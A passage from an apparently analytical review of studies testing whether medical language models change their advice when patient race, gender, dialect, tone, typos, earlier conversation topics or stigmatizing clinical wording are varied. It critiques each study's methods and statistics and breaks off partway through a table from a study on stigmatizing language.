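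The variants also change more than identity. In one pair, a 67-year-old has ringing in his ears after chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and the question is how the drug that caused it works. The White man is heterosexual, lives in an affluent suburb, understands his treatment and attends a nationally recognized cancer center. The Black man is bisexual, has a low income, is confused about his treatment and goes to a community clinic where the doctors keep changing. His insurance also made him ineligible for certain standard regimens.

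That last detail is clinical information. The right answer depends on recognizing the drug as cisplatin, a standard treatment, so a reader who learns that the patient could not have some of the standard treatments has a legitimate reason to consider other drugs. GPT-4o answered the White man's version correctly and gave a different answer to the Black man's, but it is impossible to tell from this pair whether race affected its answer. Four reviewers, two with medical training, checked the variants for changes in clinical content and edited fewer than 100 of the 4,806, so similar pairs may well remain.

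As a control, Xiao and colleagues removed the demographic details from the original questions. This made no significant difference to any model's accuracy, so light rewording alone does not explain the gaps. They also set the temperature to zero to limit random changes in the answers. A stricter control would add a background paragraph of the same length without information about the patient's social position. Without one, the effect of identity can't be separated from the effect of distraction.

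There is still a case for testing with such descriptions. In real records, poverty comes with insurance problems, confusing care and a different clinic. A model that loses 15 points of accuracy when these details appear will serve poorer patients worse, whatever causes the loss. FairMedQA is informative about that risk, but it is a poor guide to the effect of the word "Black" in an otherwise unchanged note. CPV and similar sets are better evidence for that effect.

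Selection can also distort the literature as a whole. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies, 22 of which found bias. The review warns of publication bias, which arises because researchers are more likely to write up a difference between groups and journals are more likely to accept it. If so, 22 out of 24 overstates how often such tests find bias.

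A count of positive studies also does not measure the size of the bias, since a gap of half a point and a gap of 29 points each count once. The reviewed studies cannot easily be averaged, because some report accuracy, others probabilities and others the share of images or texts that depict a group. Some have little to do with medical advice, such as a study of how the image generator DALL-E 2 portrays people in professional roles. Others tested old models. In one, GPT-3.5-turbo predicted a death rate of 56.54% for White patients and up to 62.25% for Black patients. Large studies with null results, such as Young and Matthews' audit of pain treatment, have since appeared, so a new count would probably be less one-sided.

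## Tone, typos and formatting

A patient's message can suggest who wrote it even if it doesn't mention a demographic group. Someone with health anxiety may hedge, and someone writing in a second language may make more spelling mistakes. These cues are weaker than a stated race or sex, because people in every group hedge and mistype. But tone and formatting are harder to leave out than race, because every message has them.

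In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts, and checked whether four models changed their advice.

### The nine alterations

One alteration swaps the patient's gender to represent female patients, and another removes it to represent non-binary patients and others who use gender-neutral pronouns. "Uncertain" language adds hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" to represent patients with health anxiety. "Colorful" language adds exclamations and intensifiers such as "wow" and "really" to represent patients with a dramatic manner.

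A simple script made the other five:

- exclamation: periods at the end of statements become exclamation points
- typo: random letters appear at 3% of the positions in the text
- whitespace: one to three extra spaces or line breaks appear at 1.5% of positions
- lower case: the whole text is in small letters
- upper case: the whole text is in capitals

Typos and stray spaces represent patients with limited English or little skill with technology. They also imitate errors that software can introduce when processing a message. In one example, a woman on immunotherapy for melanoma asks about a new rash. The uncertain version of her message ends with "I'm not sure", the colorful version opens with "Oh god", and the typo version contains "pastV feWw days".

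The messages came from two collections. OncQA contains GPT-4-written summaries of invented cancer patients, each with a question from the patient. r/AskaDocs contains real posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. After removing cases in which gender matters medically, Gourabathina and colleagues kept 61 of 100 OncQA cases and 147 of 175 Reddit posts. They give the total as 225, but these figures add up to 208. A separate test of conversations used 1,333 licensing-exam and dermatology cases from a third collection.

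The models were GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, which specializes in medicine. All four are now several generations old. Each model played a doctor and replied in free text, three times per message, at a temperature of 0.7. Llama-3-8B then read the replies and answered three yes-or-no questions about each one:

- Does it tell the patient to manage at home?
- Does it tell the patient to visit a clinic, urgent care or the emergency room?
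- Does it call for a medical resource, such as a lab test, a scan or a referral?

### Treatment shifts, reduced care and errors

The study uses three rates, calculated separately for each question. The treatment shift rate is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the recommendation changes. The other two count only changes toward less care:

reduced care rate = (cases that change from more care to less) ÷ (all cases)

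reduced care error rate = (cases that change from more care to less when clinicians favored more) ÷ (all cases with a clinician's label)

Clinicians' labels were available for 80% of the OncQA cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted a resampling baseline from each rate, so the results are percentage points above the level that chance alone would produce.

The table averages the four models and both collections.

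| Alteration | Shift: home | Shift: visit | Shift: resource | Less care: home | Less care: visit | Less care: resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 1.73 | 2.69 | 5.15 | 4.07 | 1.53 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 2.66 | 2.65 | 3.07 | 3.15 | 0.90 |
| Uncertain | 9.78 | 1.84 | 1.49 | 3.01 | 2.36 | −0.64 |
| Colorful | 12.93 | 5.42 | 6.88 | 6.52 | 3.77 | 1.09 |
| Exclamation | 6.77 | 2.47 | 2.20 | 3.54 | 3.61 | 0.70 |
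| Typo | 7.01 | 3.14 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.90 | −0.60 |
| Whitespace | 6.40 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 3.55 | 3.95 | 1.29 |
| Lower case | 5.97 | 1.32 | 2.10 | 5.16 | 3.85 | 1.05 |
| Upper case | 5.43 | 2.08 | 1.04 | 3.57 | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| Published average | 7.31 | 2.76 | 3.20 | 4.55 | 3.79 | 0.99 |

The average reduced care error rate was 4.12 points for home management, 2.73 for visits and 1.56 for resources. Most of the increases were statistically significant. The published averages differ from the plain means of the nine rows (the mean shift for home management is 7.72, for example), and the paper doesn't explain why.

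Advice about managing at home was the least stable, and colorful language changed it most. Swapping the patient's gender changed this advice about as often as adding typos did, so the table is no evidence that the models responded to gender in particular. Colorful rewriting also added the most text, lengthening the average OncQA input by about 15%. The study included no neutral paraphrase of similar length, so some of the effect of colorful language may come from rewording alone.

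### What "7 to 9%" means

Gourabathina and colleagues summarize the home-management result as an average increase in shifts of about 7 to 9%. Their university's news story, MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reported this as a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions". That is a different claim, because a shift rate counts changes in both directions and can rise while the number of patients told to stay at home remains the same. The individual results also extend beyond 7 to 9%, with only three of the nine alterations falling within that range.

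The table allows a rough estimate of the net effect. Call the shift rate above baseline S and the reduced care rate above baseline R. Shifts toward more care are then S − R above baseline. When a model answers the identical message twice, changes toward more care and toward less care should be equally common, so the baseline cancels out:

net move toward less care = R − (S − R) = 2R − S

For home management, the published averages give a net effect of 2 × 4.55 − 7.31, or about 1.8 points, while the plain means of the nine rows give almost exactly zero. Uncertain language (−3.8 points) and typos (−5.1 points) led models to tell fewer patients to stay at home, the opposite of the headline result. All nine alterations made the models recommend fewer visits, by 4.8 points according to the published averages. For tests and referrals, the net effect is about one point toward more care.

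This calculation assumes that both rates are shares of all cases, as the definitions indicate. The published margins of error for home management are about two to five points, so even the direction is uncertain for most individual alterations. But the calculation fits the paper's finding that overall accuracy on these two collections did not change. If wrongly reduced care became more common while accuracy stayed level, other answers must have improved by a similar amount.

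The shift toward recommending fewer visits is still concerning. Wrongly telling a patient that a visit is unnecessary may do more harm than recommending a needless one, but average accuracy weights both errors equally.

### Diagnosis in simulated conversations

In the conversation test, the models had to name a disease instead of recommending care. Each case came in four forms: the original vignette, a single question and answer between an AI doctor and an AI patient, a longer exchange, and a summary of that longer exchange. Gourabathina and colleagues left out uncertain and colorful language because clinicians, not patients, had written the cases.

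Accuracy fell by a similar amount in every form, with an average loss of 7.5 points for the vignette, 6.9 for the single question, 7.6 for the longer exchange and 7.2 for the summary. The smallest loss was 5.2 points, for exclamation marks in the vignette, and the largest was 9.1, for extra whitespace in the longer exchange.

The paper's figures do not support its conclusion, repeated by MIT News, that conversation amplifies the problem. Accuracy fell as much with the plain vignette as with the longer exchange. Overall accuracy held steady with the patient messages, but that difference could equally come from the change of task and cases.

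Such different alterations also had oddly similar effects. Swapping a patient's gender, removing it and putting the text in capitals lowered accuracy on the vignettes by 7.7, 8.5 and 8.0 points. The models may have been sensitive to many kinds of changes, or something common to all the altered versions may have lowered the scores. Testing a neutral rewording would have helped to separate these explanations.

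### Women, men and guessed gender

With most alterations, the models changed their advice about visits more often for women than for men, and more often stopped recommending a visit that a woman needed. Advice about home management varied more for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to stay at home. With extra whitespace, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. MIT News reports this figure as if it applied to every alteration.

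These comparisons are weaker than counterfactual pairs because the women and men are different people with different complaints. If the women's cases were closer to the line between staying at home and seeing a doctor, any alteration to the messages would change the advice more often for women. The whitespace result may also be confounded, because in the paper's printed example the word "male" appears twice among the stray spaces in a woman's message. This may be a typesetting error, but if the script inserted the word, it changed a gender cue as well as the formatting.

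Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender markers from each case and asked the models to guess whether the patient was male or female. When they grouped patients by the model's guess, they found gaps similar to those between actual women and men. In OncQA, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it guessed were female.

The models guessed patients' gender barely better than chance. Llama-3-8B did best, with 55% correct, and Llama-3-70B and Palmyra-Med guessed "male" too often. The gaps in advice between patients guessed to be male and female therefore reveal little about how the models treat actual women. A model could be inferring the patient's gender and basing its advice on that, but the guess and the advice could also have a common cause. If a model associates mild complaints with women, it will guess "female" for mild cases and also recommend less urgent care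 for them, and it would give the same advice without inferring gender. A tester would have to change the model's guess while keeping the complaint fixed to distinguish between these explanations.

The removal of gender was also imperfect. In the paper's example, the melanoma patient is a woman, but the record that should no longer mention gender has "male" in the gender field. It is unclear how often this happened. Wherever it did, the model could simply have copied the wrong label.

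### One small model in three roles

Llama-3-8B wrote the gender, uncertain and colorful versions, was one of the four models tested, and labeled all four models' replies. If it dropped or softened a symptom while rewriting a message, the medical facts changed too. A change in tone could also count as a change in treatment if it mislabeled a reassuring reply as advice to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues checked the rewrites and labels by hand, which reduces both risks. Simple scripts made the other five alterations, so rewriting errors cannot explain those results.

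The choice of labeler can matter a great deal. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models label replies to mental health questions, using the same three categories of home management, visits and resources. The labelers' average Cohen's kappa was 0.118, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On resources, two labelers agreed on 97.58% of replies but had a kappa of zero, because both answered "no" almost every time and did not agree on the exceptions.

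Two labelers produced opposite results for writing style. By one labeler's classifications, patients who gave few details received more recommendations to visit a doctor than patients who gave many, and by the other's, they received fewer. Both differences were statistically significant, and both labelers classified the same replies. None of the three labelers was Llama-3-8B, so this does not show that Llama-3-8B's labels were wrong, but it shows why one small labeler is a weak basis for a finding about tone.

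A second run of the main experiment, at a temperature of zero, raises more doubts because its results are reported inconsistently. *The Medium is the Message* states in its text that the baseline was taken to be 0% and that the alterations flipped 24% of recommendations on average, but its table gives 24% as the baseline. In the table, swapping gender raises the home-management rate to 32.5%, while colorful language raises it only to 25.5% and typos to 24.8%. If the table is correct, colorful language is no longer the most disruptive alteration, and typos have almost no effect.

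### Models compared with medical students

People also react to wording, so a fair test of a model needs a human comparison. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 800 clinical texts and had both models and people answer the three care questions. Of these, 500 came from OncQA and r/AskaDocs, in five versions: original, gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain and colorful. The other 300 were exam and dermatology cases in three formats: the original vignette, a conversation between two AI agents, and an AI-written summary of the patient's side of that conversation.

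Thirty-six medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians, gave 7,200 answers, with three students reading each text. No student saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4, two Llama models and a larger version of Palmyra-Med gave 28,800 answers. The models were much more cautious than the students, who recommended home management about 37% more often.

Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that changes to gender and style affect models more than people, while AI-written conversations and summaries affect people more than models. They used a different measure for each half of this conclusion, which could explain some of the contrast.

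For gender and style, they used mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the altered ones:

MI = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) P(b))]

where a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the altered version, and the sum covers all four combinations of yes and no. They read a low value as instability. But the value is also low when someone gives nearly the same answer to every case, because there is little variation to predict. Suppose a model recommends home management for 1 patient in 100 and never changes its mind. Its mutual information is 0.08 bits. A student who recommends it for half the patients, and changes one answer in five after the rewrite, scores 0.28 bits. The perfectly stable model looks less stable than the student.

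The models in the study almost never recommended home management and almost always recommended tests, so their lower scores are weak evidence that gender and style affected them more.

The measure for the change of format was the raw share of answers that changed, so a model that always gives the same answer looks very stable. The students changed about 20% more of their answers than the models did. When they read summaries, they recommended home management over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often.

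The students may have had good reason to change their answers. The AI patient revealed only what the AI doctor asked about, so a summary could lack a symptom that was in the original vignette. If so, it made sense for the students to give less alarming advice, and the models' consistency was not a strength. The versions also went to different students, who often disagreed with one another, so some answers would have changed even if the format had no effect.

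### A repeat with practicing physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gender and tone alterations with ten physicians, who averaged 12 years of experience. Its benchmark has 6,232 texts based on 1,954 cases and does not cover typos, whitespace or capitals. Its five models date from 2024 and 2025, so it is not evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

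The design fixes some earlier weaknesses. GPT-4o wrote milder versions, adding at most one or two words per sentence. The models answered the three questions directly, so no second model had to interpret a free-text reply. Each model's final answer was the majority answer from three runs, which reduces random variation.

With colorful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points on each of the two collections of patient messages. Some of that drop may have occurred because rewriting accidentally changed medically relevant details. A stricter analysis therefore compares each model's accuracy before and after rewriting only on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. In that analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of about 5 points with colorful language. The table gives the average change in accuracy over the four alterations, in percentage points.

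| Model | Home | Visit | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

(For DeepSeek on visits, the paper's own summary gives −12.5. Its detailed results average −22.5, which is also the figure needed to produce its overall average of −14.2.)

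DeepSeek's accuracy on visits fell by a similar amount with every alteration. It fell by 23.1 points when the gender was swapped, 23.7 when it was removed, 21.4 with colorful language and 21.8 with uncertain language. A gender bias or a reaction to emotion would probably not produce four such similar drops. A more likely cause is something that all the rewritten versions share, perhaps GPT-4o's rewriting itself or a difference in how the original cases were run. GPT-4o's pattern looks more like a real effect of tone, because its accuracy on visits fell by 8 to 9 points with the two tone changes and by about 3 with the two gender changes.

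On these cases the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is not good evidence that physicians' answers are stable, because the analysis had already excluded every case in which their majority answer changed. Those were between 9.4% and 26.5% of cases, depending on the question and the alteration. Different physicians read the different versions, so some of those changes reflect ordinary disagreement between doctors. In the full set, swapping or removing gender lowered the physicians' accuracy by at most 2.4 points, which is better evidence that gender made little difference to them.

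Most accuracy gaps between female and male patients were not significant. The main exception was MedGemma, whose accuracy on visits was 8.5 points lower for women. After the swap, when the text described these women as men, their cases still scored 5.5 points lower. If the word "woman" had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it, so the women's cases seem to have been harder for MedGemma for some other reason.

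Two other recent benchmarks suggest that tone has a limited effect. *DischargeSim* (2025) simulates conversations with patients who are leaving the hospital. The factual accuracy of the models' explanations stayed fairly stable whether the patient was anxious, neutral or deflective, and larger Qwen models reacted less to emotion than smaller ones. In *Green Shielding* (2026), putting exam questions in the first person or adding urgency and anxiety to them affected performance less than changing the questions' content or format did.

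### When brittleness is unfair

The direction of the effect differs between studies. In *The Medium is the Message*, models recommended fewer visits when messages were altered. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting made this worse. The direction also differs between individual cases. When a patient with stomach pain sounded less certain, all five models switched to recommending tests that the physicians considered unnecessary. The same change for a cancer patient who had trouble swallowing led four of the five to stop recommending a visit and tests that the physicians considered necessary.

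The 2025 paper attributes its results to "overall brittleness in the model's behavior" and says it does not claim that any particular change will reliably occur. Brittleness means that advice changes for no good reason, whereas directional bias means that a given cue consistently pushes advice one way, such as toward less care for women. The evidence for brittleness is much stronger, though the size of the effect varies widely between models.

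Brittleness can still be unfair if it affects some groups more than others. Suppose that a feature such as stray spacing appears in a share s of a group's messages and raises the rate of wrongly reduced care by e. The resulting gap between groups A and B is

gap = (s for A − s for B) × e

In the 2025 study, extra whitespace raised the rate of wrongly dropped visits by 2.4 percentage points. If half of one group's messages had such spacing, compared with a tenth of another group's, the gap between the groups' rates would be 0.4 × 2.4, or about one percentage point. That is a small added risk for one patient, but it would affect many people in a service that answers millions.

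These experiments estimate e but not s. Gourabathina and colleagues took the link between writing style and patient groups from earlier research on how patients communicate, rather than collecting messages from the groups themselves. Random letters in 3% of positions are a poor imitation of second-language English, which differs more in grammar and word choice. The real gap could be larger or smaller than an estimate based on artificial typos.

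Tone can also be evidence of how ill a patient is. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a triage test in which some simulated patients exaggerate their symptoms and others play them down. "Worst pain ever" may come from someone with a minor ailment or from an accurate reporter in critical condition, so a model has to work out whether the patient tends to exaggerate or understate before it can judge the illness. A model that did this well would give the same advice for the same illness however the patient described it, but a single message may not contain enough information for that. "Some difficulty swallowing" could be an understated report of a serious symptom or an accurate report of a mild one. When the wording leaves that open, a change in advice is harder to call an error.

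## Wording that implies who the patient is

Dialect is the best-known implied cue, although the main evidence about it concerns jobs and criminal trials, not medicine. Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialect with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge what each speaker is like. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this technique to 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The prompts presented tweets in African American English, including one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and tweets in standard American English. They asked what the writer was like and never mentioned race. In one part of the study, the standard American English tweets were direct translations of the African American English ones.

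The models linked African American English to adjectives such as "lazy" and "ignorant", which resemble the stereotypes that Americans reported in the 1930s more than those they reported in 2012. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random noise, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

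When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Training with human feedback had improved these associations but had no clear effect on the ones that dialect triggered. Such training often relies on a reward model, which scores answers by how highly people are likely to rate them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models predicted human preferences less accurately for texts in African American Language (by 4% on average) and often gave these texts lower scores than equivalents in mainstream English. Feedback training could therefore leave dialect prejudice in place or add to it, although Mire and colleagues did not test medical advice.

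It is hard to predict from these results how dialect affects medical advice. A model that rates speakers of a dialect less favorably might recommend less care for them, but one that associates the dialect with poorer health might recommend more.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* combined 185 descriptions of symptoms with 24 ways of asking whether to seek care, and used GPT-5 nano to translate the questions into African American Vernacular English. For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" became "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". A native speaker checked all 546 translated components and corrected 2.

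The researchers signalled race through dialect, names, earlier conversations or explicit labels, and for each cue divided the rate at which a model recommended care to Black users by its rate for White users. This ratio ranged from 0.983 to 1.025 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.993 to 1.077 for GPT-5.2 and 1.001 to 1.075 for OLMo 2 7B. Dialect and explicit labels were more likely than names or conversations to move the ratio away from 1. OLMo 2 recommended slightly more care for Black users with every cue, including dialect, so harsher verdicts in a mock trial do not imply less medical care.

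The dialect comparison uses the original question in standard English as its reference, rather than a separate White dialect. Translation therefore changes the wording as well as the implied race, and the study includes no neutral paraphrase to measure the effect of wording alone. That effect can be large. In a repeated test of 150 health questions, the way a prompt conveyed identity affected GPT-5.2's recommendations more than which race it conveyed. The model recommended care in 72% to 92% of responses depending on the type of cue, while repeated runs of the same condition varied by about one percentage point.

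When the user writes in another language, the advice can also change because the model infers a location. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* supports this explanation with two controls: prompts that state a location, and back-translation, which helps rule out errors from translating the symptoms.

### Earlier conversation

Kearney and colleagues put medical questions after 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a dataset of exchanges between people in many countries and 21 chatbots. Some participants could talk about anything, while others had to discuss their values or something controversial. None of these conversations led naturally to the medical question that followed.

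Each of the 102 medical questions gives a symptom and how long it has lasted. It then asks whether to see a doctor, go to the emergency room, treat the problem at home or ignore it. Kearney and colleagues put every conversation before every question, which makes 817,122 prompts for each of their two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. They did not sample answers, but read off the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no":

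p = P(yes) ÷ [P(yes) + P(no)]

This avoids the chance variation that a resampling baseline measures, but a statistical model still has to separate variation between conversations from differences between groups.

Kearney and colleagues used a generalized linear mixed model. In simplified form, it predicts the expected value μ of this probability as

log[μ ÷ (1 − μ)] = constant + group effect + controls + random effects

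The left side is the log odds of a "yes". The controls include the type of conversation and, in most comparisons, other traits such as age or gender. The random effects account for some people, and some of the 21 chatbots, contributing several conversations.

To measure sensitivity, they fitted this model to each question separately and counted the questions on which a group's answers differed significantly (p < 0.05) from the reference group's. To measure bias, they fitted it to all the questions together and tested whether the chatbot recommended care to one group more often overall. A chatbot that recommended care to women more often for headaches but less often for coughs could have high sensitivity and no bias.

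Llama's answers to Black and White users differed significantly on a little under half of the medical questions. Llama and Qwen3 both tended to recommend care more often to non-White users than to White users, except for users of mixed ethnicity, to whom they recommended it less often. They also recommended care less often to older users than to younger ones. The strongest bias was in Qwen3, which recommended care less often to non-binary users than to men.

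With 102 tests at p < 0.05, about five questions would be significant by chance even if identity had no effect. Chance cannot plausibly explain why nearly half of the questions were significant, but it could explain a good part of the 10% to 20% that Kearney and colleagues report for non-binary users across their five subjects. The tests also use the same conversations, so if one group's conversations happen to contain something that makes a model cautious, many questions can become significant together.

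Sensitivity also depends on group size. A tiny difference can be significant in a large group, while a much larger one can go undetected among the few non-binary participants. The score therefore does not show which group's advice changed most.

The test of overall bias may exaggerate its certainty. Each conversation contributes 102 answers, and the statistical model has no term for the individual conversation. Kearney and colleagues left out the term for the person because its variance was close to zero, but one person's conversations can differ greatly from each other. If answers that follow the same conversation have a correlation of ρ, the true standard error is larger than the calculated one by a factor of about

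√[1 + (102 − 1)ρ]

Even a correlation of 0.05 would make it about 2.5 times as large, and some of the smaller effects might then no longer be significant.

The effects are small. On the paper's charts, those for ethnicity and gender are around 0.1 or less in log odds. An effect of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of recommending care to 52.5%, but a 95% chance only to about 95.5%. Kearney and colleagues chose, for each symptom, the duration and phrasing that left the model most uncertain, so the change in probability is near its largest on their questions and would probably be smaller on the average medical question.

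Most of the Black participants in PRISM are from Africa, and the analysis of ethnicity does not control for region. The result for Black users therefore largely compares people from Africa with White people from elsewhere, and it is weak evidence about Black Americans.

### Topic and group differences

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) largely repeated the experiment with three other models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. They used the PRISM conversations and another 26,521 from participants in India and the United States. They drew 50 questions at random from each subject and recorded the model's answer instead of its probabilities.

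Medical and legal advice showed the fewest significant differences between groups, and even the significant differences were small. Across the four subjects with yes-or-no questions, the average gap between the two most different groups ranged from 0.66 to 2.22 percentage points. The largest single gap, on government benefits, was 4.86 points, or about two questions in 50. Individual conversations, by contrast, could change the answers by up to 50 points.

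Recording only the final answer can hide small shifts, since a model that moves from a 60% to a 70% chance of "yes" still answers "yes". But patients see the final answer, so it is the more useful measure of practical harm.

Neplenbroek and colleagues report that users very rarely state their identity in the conversations used for the repeat, so such statements are unlikely to explain much of the effect.

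Conversation topic was generally the strongest predictor of the answers in a regression by Neplenbroek and colleagues, which compared it with many others, including emotion, politeness, readability and the user's demographic group. Although these topics have no bearing on whether a symptom needs attention, users who had talked about pets or adventurous holidays were more likely to be advised to see a doctor, and users who had asked for creative writing or discussed relationships were less likely.

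For every model and subject, answers differed more between two users who had discussed different topics than between two who had discussed the same one. The table shows how much Gemma's salary recommendations differed on average between two users.

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to the difference, while changing the group adds only $4 to $25.

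Topic can still produce a group gap, because people from different groups talk about different things. Neplenbroek and colleagues believe the models told users in Europe and the Americas to see a doctor more often because those users discuss pets more often. But topic accounts for only part of the group differences, since adding it to the regression reduced the influence of demographic features by about 15%. PRISM's topic labels are coarse and leave 30% of conversations unclassified, so better labels might explain more.

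Neplenbroek and colleagues found more recommendations for users in Europe and the Americas, which is also difficult to reconcile with Kearney and colleagues' finding of more recommendations for Black users, most of whom came from Africa. The studies used different models and questions, and either could explain the discrepancy. Because their results point in different directions, the studies are a poor basis for claiming that chatbots in general favor one group.

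One arm of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* compares advice to Black and White Americans more directly by holding the topic steady. Each set of four conversations starts from the same opening message, and the users are one Black woman, one Black man, one White woman and one White man. When models were given these conversations as context, their average advice to Black and White users was nearly the same. The 888,000 health prompts draw on only 50 such sets, so the evidence is less extensive than the number of prompts suggests. This is still the best available test of whether a US user's race, as conveyed by an earlier conversation, changes medical advice.

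### The patient's own telling

Apart from dialect, a patient's account of an illness differs from a doctor's because it may include money worries, family, home remedies and metaphors, and it leaves out technical terms. Singh and colleagues measured how such accounts affect the diagnosis and treatment choices of 12 open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on 1,000 medical licensing questions.

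Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrote each case in three versions. The clinical version reads like a doctor's note. In the other two, the patient speaks in the first person. The socioeconomic version mentions financial and work pressures, while the cultural version refers to family and tradition and describes symptoms through metaphor. The prompts barred the model from naming a demographic group, and a separate check confirmed that each version kept every fact in the original.

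| | Clinical | Socioeconomic | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 63.5% | 54.6% | 53.1% |
| Average length (original: 137 words) | 117 words | 261 words | 301 words |
| States the age in figures | 99.9% | 50.7% | 52.1% |
| Adds a medically relevant detail | 22.6% | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Doctors' rating of realism, out of 5 | 4.89 | 4.64 | 4.19 |
| Temperature of the generator | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

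Accuracy averaged 9.6 percentage points lower on the two versions told in the patient's voice than on the clinical version (95% interval 8.2 to 11.0), which means the models made 26% more errors. All 12 models did worse on both patient versions, and the largest model had the fourth-largest drop. The study found no link between model size and the drop in accuracy, though 12 models are too few to rule out a modest one, and all of them are much smaller than the leading chatbots.

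In the case of the shopkeeper with dementia, Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook his metaphor of phantoms and spirits for a symptom. The socioeconomic version casts doubt on this explanation. It never mentions spirits, yet the answers split the same way, with eight models choosing Lewy body dementia, two the correct answer and one Huntington's disease. Three of the 11 models had also chosen Lewy body dementia for the clinical version. The other five were probably misled by something that the two patient versions share.

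The patient versions are longer and contain more medical detail, so Singh and colleagues checked whether these differences could explain the penalty. Length apparently could not, because the penalty was 9.4 points for the shorter half of the retellings and 9.8 for the longer half. They tested the other explanations on subsets of the questions:

| Questions included | Number | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
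| All | 1,000 | 9.6 points |
| At most one relevant detail added to each patient version | 344 | 9.4 points |
| Age in figures in both patient versions | 299 | 8.5 points |
| Both of these restrictions | 106 | 6.5 points (2.6 to 10.5) |
| Socioeconomic version ends with the full original text | 84 | 6.8 points (3.2 to 10.6) |

Added details seem to matter little, and a missing age explains a small part of the penalty. On the strictest subset the penalty falls by about a third, but its interval includes the full 9.6 points. The last row compares only the clinical and socioeconomic versions, for which the overall difference is 8.9 points. Those 84 retellings contain every word of the original, so something in the added narrative, not missing information, made the models perform worse.

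A more serious problem is that Singh and colleagues set the generator's temperature to 0.25 for the clinical version and 0.90 for the patient versions. A higher temperature produces more varied and unusual wording, which could make a case harder to follow regardless of who seems to be speaking. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of voice from that of temperature. A neutral retelling of the same length, also generated at 0.90, would control for this.

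Only 30% of the socioeconomic versions and 58% of the cultural ones kept the exam's final question word for word. In one version, the shopkeeper asks "What's going on with me?" where the exam asks for the most likely diagnosis. The answer options usually make the task clear, but a weak model could lose some points if the question is vague. Rewriting the patient's account as a clinical case and restoring the exam's question roughly halved the penalty.

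Familiarity with the exam might also help models on the clinical version, since its style is closest to text they may have seen in training. The penalty was 9.0 points on questions from the exam dataset's public test set and 9.7 points on questions from its training set, so a large effect of memorization is unlikely, although only 139 questions came from the test set.

Every patient in the study speaks as either a poorer or a more traditional person, so the study does not show that these patients get worse answers than other patients. It has no version in which a well-off patient describes the illness plainly in the first person. The 9.6-point difference is therefore between a doctor's account and a patient's, and the two kinds of patient differ by only 1.5 points. The patients' voices were also generated by a language model and may not match how such people talk. Three physicians judged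 them fairly realistic, but no members of the communities concerned reviewed them.

The result still matters to anyone who chooses a medical chatbot by its exam score, because those exams are written in a clinician's style, while patients will type something closer to the other two versions.

### Words that clinicians write about patients

In a hospital, a model often reads a clinician's description of the patient rather than the patient's own words. Clinicians sometimes use stigmatizing language, which casts doubt on a patient's account, blames the patient or describes them in a demeaning way. Even when this language doesn't suggest a demographic group, it suggests what kind of person the patient is. It can also create a gap between groups in the model's advice if clinicians use it more often for some groups than others.

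Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then prepared 21 stigmatizing changes to each note, seven of each type. These examples come from the sickle cell note:

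| Type | Neutral wording | Stigmatizing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
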